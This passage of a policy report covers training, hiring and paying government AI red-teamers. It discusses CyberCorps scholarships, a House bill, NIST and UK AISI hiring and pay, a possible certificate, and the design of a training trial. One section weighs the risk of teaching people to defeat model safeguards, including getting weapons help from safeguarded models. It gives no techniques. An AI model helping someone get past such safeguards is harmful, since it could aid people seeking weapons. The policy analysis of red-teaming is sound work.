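CyberCorps, the first programme in the table, is the main American precedent for public training of security specialists. It pays tuition and a stipend for up to three years, and graduates must then work in an approved cybersecurity job, usually in government, for as long as they held the scholarship. Its NSF budget was about $72 million in the 2025 financial year, and between 970 and 1,318 students have held scholarships in each year since 2018. The rough cost per student above is based on these figures.

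For many years the programme seems to have worked well. About 81 per cent of the scholars who found their first job between 2015 and October 2025 did so within six months of graduating. In a survey, 72 per cent of supervisors rated CyberCorps graduates above other graduates in similar jobs. However, universities select the scholars competitively, so they might have been better employees than other graduates even without the programme.

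Evidence on whether scholars stay in government is mixed. Among 440 former scholars who had finished their service one to eight years earlier, almost half had left their first position within three years. The survey counted changing jobs within the same employer as leaving, so the share who left government could be much smaller.

Graduates of the programme must repay their scholarships as loans if they haven't found an approved job within 18 months. In 2025, government agencies withdrew job and internship offers because of cutbacks and hiring freezes, and participants told CyberScoop that they regretted signing up. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) describes one student who expected to owe $150,000 on top of more than $100,000 of earlier debt and no longer wanted to work for the government.

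The number of agency representatives at the programme's job fair had already fallen before the freeze. In January 2025 there were 338, down from 426 the previous year, while the number of students rose from 835 to 946.

In November 2025 the federal personnel office promised a "mass deferment" of the deadlines, and the next month CISA opened 100 places to CyberCorps students (Route Fifty, *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students*, 2025). But by May 2026 CISA had dropped its plans for summer interns during a shutdown of its parent department. The government also suspended the rule that about 70 per cent of graduates should go to federal jobs (Nextgov/FCW, *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline*, 2026). In mid-2026 CyberScoop described a growing backlog of unplaced graduates.

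A scholarship for red-teamers should not make students bear this risk. The government could cancel the debt of any graduate it does not offer a suitable job. It could also count work for a university, a non-profit tester or a foreign ally's institute as service. Better still, agencies could commit to a number of jobs before the students enrol, although a later administration might break the promise.

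The money for scholarships could be spent on higher salaries instead. A two-year scholarship costs perhaps $125,000, in return for two years of service. Spread over those two years, the same sum would raise a recent CyberCorps graduate's salary from the average of about $85,000 to about $147,000. A scholarship adds someone new to the field. Higher pay would attract people who can already do the job, so it is probably the better use of the money if skilled testers exist but work elsewhere.

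CyberCorps is now moving towards AI. Officials warned in a spring 2026 email that new students "will not be employable" on graduation without a significant AI background, Nextgov/FCW reports. New scholars must be proficient either in using AI for cybersecurity or in making AI systems secure, so a student can meet the requirement without testing a model. NSF made the first awards under the renamed programme, CyberAICorps, to 14 universities. Vanderbilt's project is about secure and trustworthy AI, but most of the 14 project titles emphasise AI as a tool for cybersecurity, and none mentions red-teaming. NSF could change this cheaply by requiring every funded university to offer one practical course in testing AI.

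### What the House bill would add

The American Leadership in AI Act, a U.S. House bill, would allow but not require NSF to fund scholarships in AI for up to five years. The eligible subjects include the "assessment" of AI, so a degree in AI testing would qualify. NSF could give priority to teaching, manufacturing and farming, but the bill doesn't list red-teaming as a priority. It also doesn't mention any duty for recipients to work for the government.

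The bill would also create up to eight centres of AI excellence at community colleges and technical schools. They would spread good teaching practice and help students get apprenticeships and other practical experience. As drafted, the centres would mostly promote the use of AI in education and work, but one could specialise in testing. It might recruit former call-centre workers, nurses or translators, whose knowledge of users red teams need.

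A less prominent clause would pay people from industry to teach students for up to a year. This may be more useful, because working red-teamers could bring knowledge that isn't in any textbook yet. NSF also plans to retrain existing lecturers, with a summer institute in 2026 that included practice with adversarial tools.

The bill's plan for evaluating the scholarships is weak. NSF would have seven years to report, and could meet the requirement by counting how many students finished their degrees and intended to enter the workforce. Those counts would not show where graduates worked or whether they could find flaws.

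### Hiring, secondments and clearances

Special hiring authority lets an agency appoint someone without the usual competition or pay scale. Federal agencies can already hire CyberCorps graduates without a competition and later make them permanent. NIST has a separate power, dating from 2022, to appoint up to 15 critical technical experts, which would lapse in 2027. The House bill would extend this power by two years, while S. 3952 would extend it to the end of 2035 and raise the limit to 30 experts. The posts serve all of NIST, so the AI testing centre would get only some of them.

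S. 3952 would also make short-term help harder to use. Non-federal employees who do AI work for an agency under the bill, including contractors and consultants, would have to certify that they will not perform "inherently governmental functions". The agency head would also have to sign the certification and send a copy to Congress. Each year an inspector general would audit how many such people the agency used, what they did and who paid them. The audit is sensible, because an AI company that pays a secondee's salary may influence what the secondee tests. Requiring the agency head's signature for a chemist who comes in for two days is excessive. A simpler rule would bar secondees from testing models made by their employer or its direct competitors.

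Seconding government testers to a developer would let them learn how the newest systems work. The agency might then lose them to the developer, given how many of Anthropic's fellows stayed at the company. It could ask them to return for at least as long as they were away, much as CyberCorps does, but with a modest penalty for not returning instead of a six-figure debt.

Security clearances restrict who can do the most sensitive tests. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. A new arrival could start on unclassified work at once, but the ordinary British clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence, and the highest level usually requires ten. Funders can reduce the delay by starting the checks during training. They can also divide the work, so that a cleared specialist writes the secret scenario and an uncleared one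 builds the test software and checks the statistics.

### Pay, and what UK AISI has done about it

Training testers for government does little good if they leave as soon as they are skilled. An Anthropic fellow's stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, more than twice the average salary of recent CyberCorps graduates and well above the $115,000 average for those graduates with doctorates. Fellows are trainees, so permanent staff at a leading developer presumably earn more.

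British pay scales have the same problem. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) gives a median salary of £43,350 for digital specialists in the civil service, compared with £48,790 for policy staff. According to the report, specialist pay does not follow market rates and extra payments stop at the top of each grade, so a good engineer may have to change jobs to earn more.

UK AISI has escaped much of this because its technical posts fall outside the standard digital pay framework. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an advertisement carried by IT Jobs Watch, offers £145,000 at the top level, made up of a £68,770 salary and a £76,230 technical allowance. Anthropic's British stipend of £2,310 a week is equivalent to about £120,000 a year, so the institute can at least compete with a trainee's pay. The government also pays nearly 29 per cent of the base salary into a pension,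 about £20,000 a year, but pays nothing on the allowance.

The institute also got permission to hire faster. The Civil Service Commission, the regulator that normally enforces open competition, allowed it exceptions in a pilot described in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In return, the Commission publishes all the exceptions it approves for senior posts. It considers the pilot a success and has extended the approach to other organisations. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology adviser, says the pilot helped the institute compete for highly technical staff. UK AISI now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

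These measures have clearly helped recruitment, but the hiring figures don't show how long people stay. When the institute began hiring in 2023, it advertised salaries of £85,000 to £135,000, according to The Stack. The top figure has since risen by about 7 per cent, probably less than prices have. The institute has also advertised for someone to lead its work on pay and retention, including "non-standard reward approaches" (AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*), so it evidently doesn't think the problem is solved.

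Governments can't outbid AI companies for staff. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, quotes a British report that calls matching private pay unrealistic but argues that the civil service still needs a realistic offer. One of the report's proposals would let technology staff exchange pension contributions for salary, which could give someone at UK AISI's top level up to £20,000 more a year before tax. Public bodies can also offer work that companies can't, such as comparing several developers' models. Letting researchers publish would cost almost nothing and might matter a great deal to them, so the restrictions on the American centre look especially unwise.

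Modest spending on retention can pay for itself. Suppose a team of 20 loses 30 per cent of its testers each year and spends $127,000, the cost of an Anthropic fellowship, on training each replacement. Halving the departures would avoid three replacements and save $381,000 a year, enough to give each tester a $19,000 raise. Such a raise might not halve departures, but an agency could test this by offering it to some teams before others.

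### Should there be a certificate?

A hospital that wants to hire a red team has no easy way to tell a good one from a bad one. A certificate could help. Computer security has the OSCP, a well-known qualification for people who test networks, which gives candidates almost 24 hours to break into a set of machines and another 24 to write a report. These tasks test some of the same skills as the course above.

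But an exam on particular attacks would go out of date quickly, as the attacks from Gray Swan's earlier prompt injection competition did once GPT-5.6 appeared. Training companies would still have reason to teach whatever the exam covered, and an examining body needs time to agree on changes.

A certificate in forming hypotheses, validating findings and writing reports would stay useful longer. Each year's exam could use new systems with newly planted flaws, and certificates could expire after two years. But buyers might start to demand one from every tester, which would exclude the consumer lawyer or the Polish speaker whom the furniture retailer needed for a few days. If governments require the certificate at all, they should at first require it only of team leaders.

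A certificate is also worth little unless it predicts performance. Before a government endorses one, certified and uncertified testers with similar experience should attack the same unfamiliar system. If the certified group neither found more real flaws nor reported fewer false ones, buyers would gain nothing by paying more for certified testers.

### Does training spread harmful skills?

A course that teaches people to defeat safeguards will teach some people who want to cause harm. This has happened in computer security, where two Americans who had worked for firms that help ransomware victims pleaded guilty in 2025 to carrying out ransomware attacks.

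Supporters of training can reply that most of the techniques are already public. Criminals don't need a ten-week course when software can choose and run known attacks from a request in plain English. Much of the course, such as how to measure a grader's error rate, would also be useless to them. If a scheme trained 2,000 people and one in 1,000 later misused what they had learned, the training would add only the harm that those two people could not have done otherwise. The other 1,998 might protect many users by finding flaws.

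This reply is convincing for shopping assistants but much less so for biological weapons. Very few people know both how to grow a dangerous virus and how to get detailed help from a model with safeguards, and teaching a malicious biologist the second skill could do enormous damage. Open courses should therefore use harmless secrets for practice, as NIST did with television plots. Advanced work on weapons should be limited to vetted people using isolated systems. Vetting will miss some dishonest people, but it seems worth the trouble for such a small group.

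### How to test a training scheme

Popular programmes are well suited to a fair trial because they have to reject most applicants anyway. A funder could screen applicants for basic ability and then choose among the qualified ones by lottery. Those not chosen would get a reading list, free access to the same models and payment for the same 100 hours of practice. Any difference between the groups would then come from the teaching, not from practice or talent.

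At the end, everyone would test the same unfamiliar system with planted flaws. Examiners who didn't know who had taken the course would count each person's distinct, valid findings per hour and false findings, and note how serious each finding was. Independent testers would then try to reproduce one randomly chosen finding from each person's report. If they succeeded with 40 per cent of the untrained group's reports and 60 per cent of the trained group's, the trial would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Training 100 people at $2,200 each would cost $220,000, and paying all 200 people $30 an hour for their 100 hours would cost another $600,000.

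The researchers should contact both groups again after six months and two years. They should ask who still tests AI, for which employer and at what pay, and about distress and reasons for leaving. They should also repeat the skills test on a newer system to see whether the effects of the training have lasted. They should not offer the control group the course after the exam, even though offering it would be kinder and would make recruitment easier. If they did, they could no longer tell from the two groups' later careers whether the training had produced more testers or had gone to people who would have become testers anyway.
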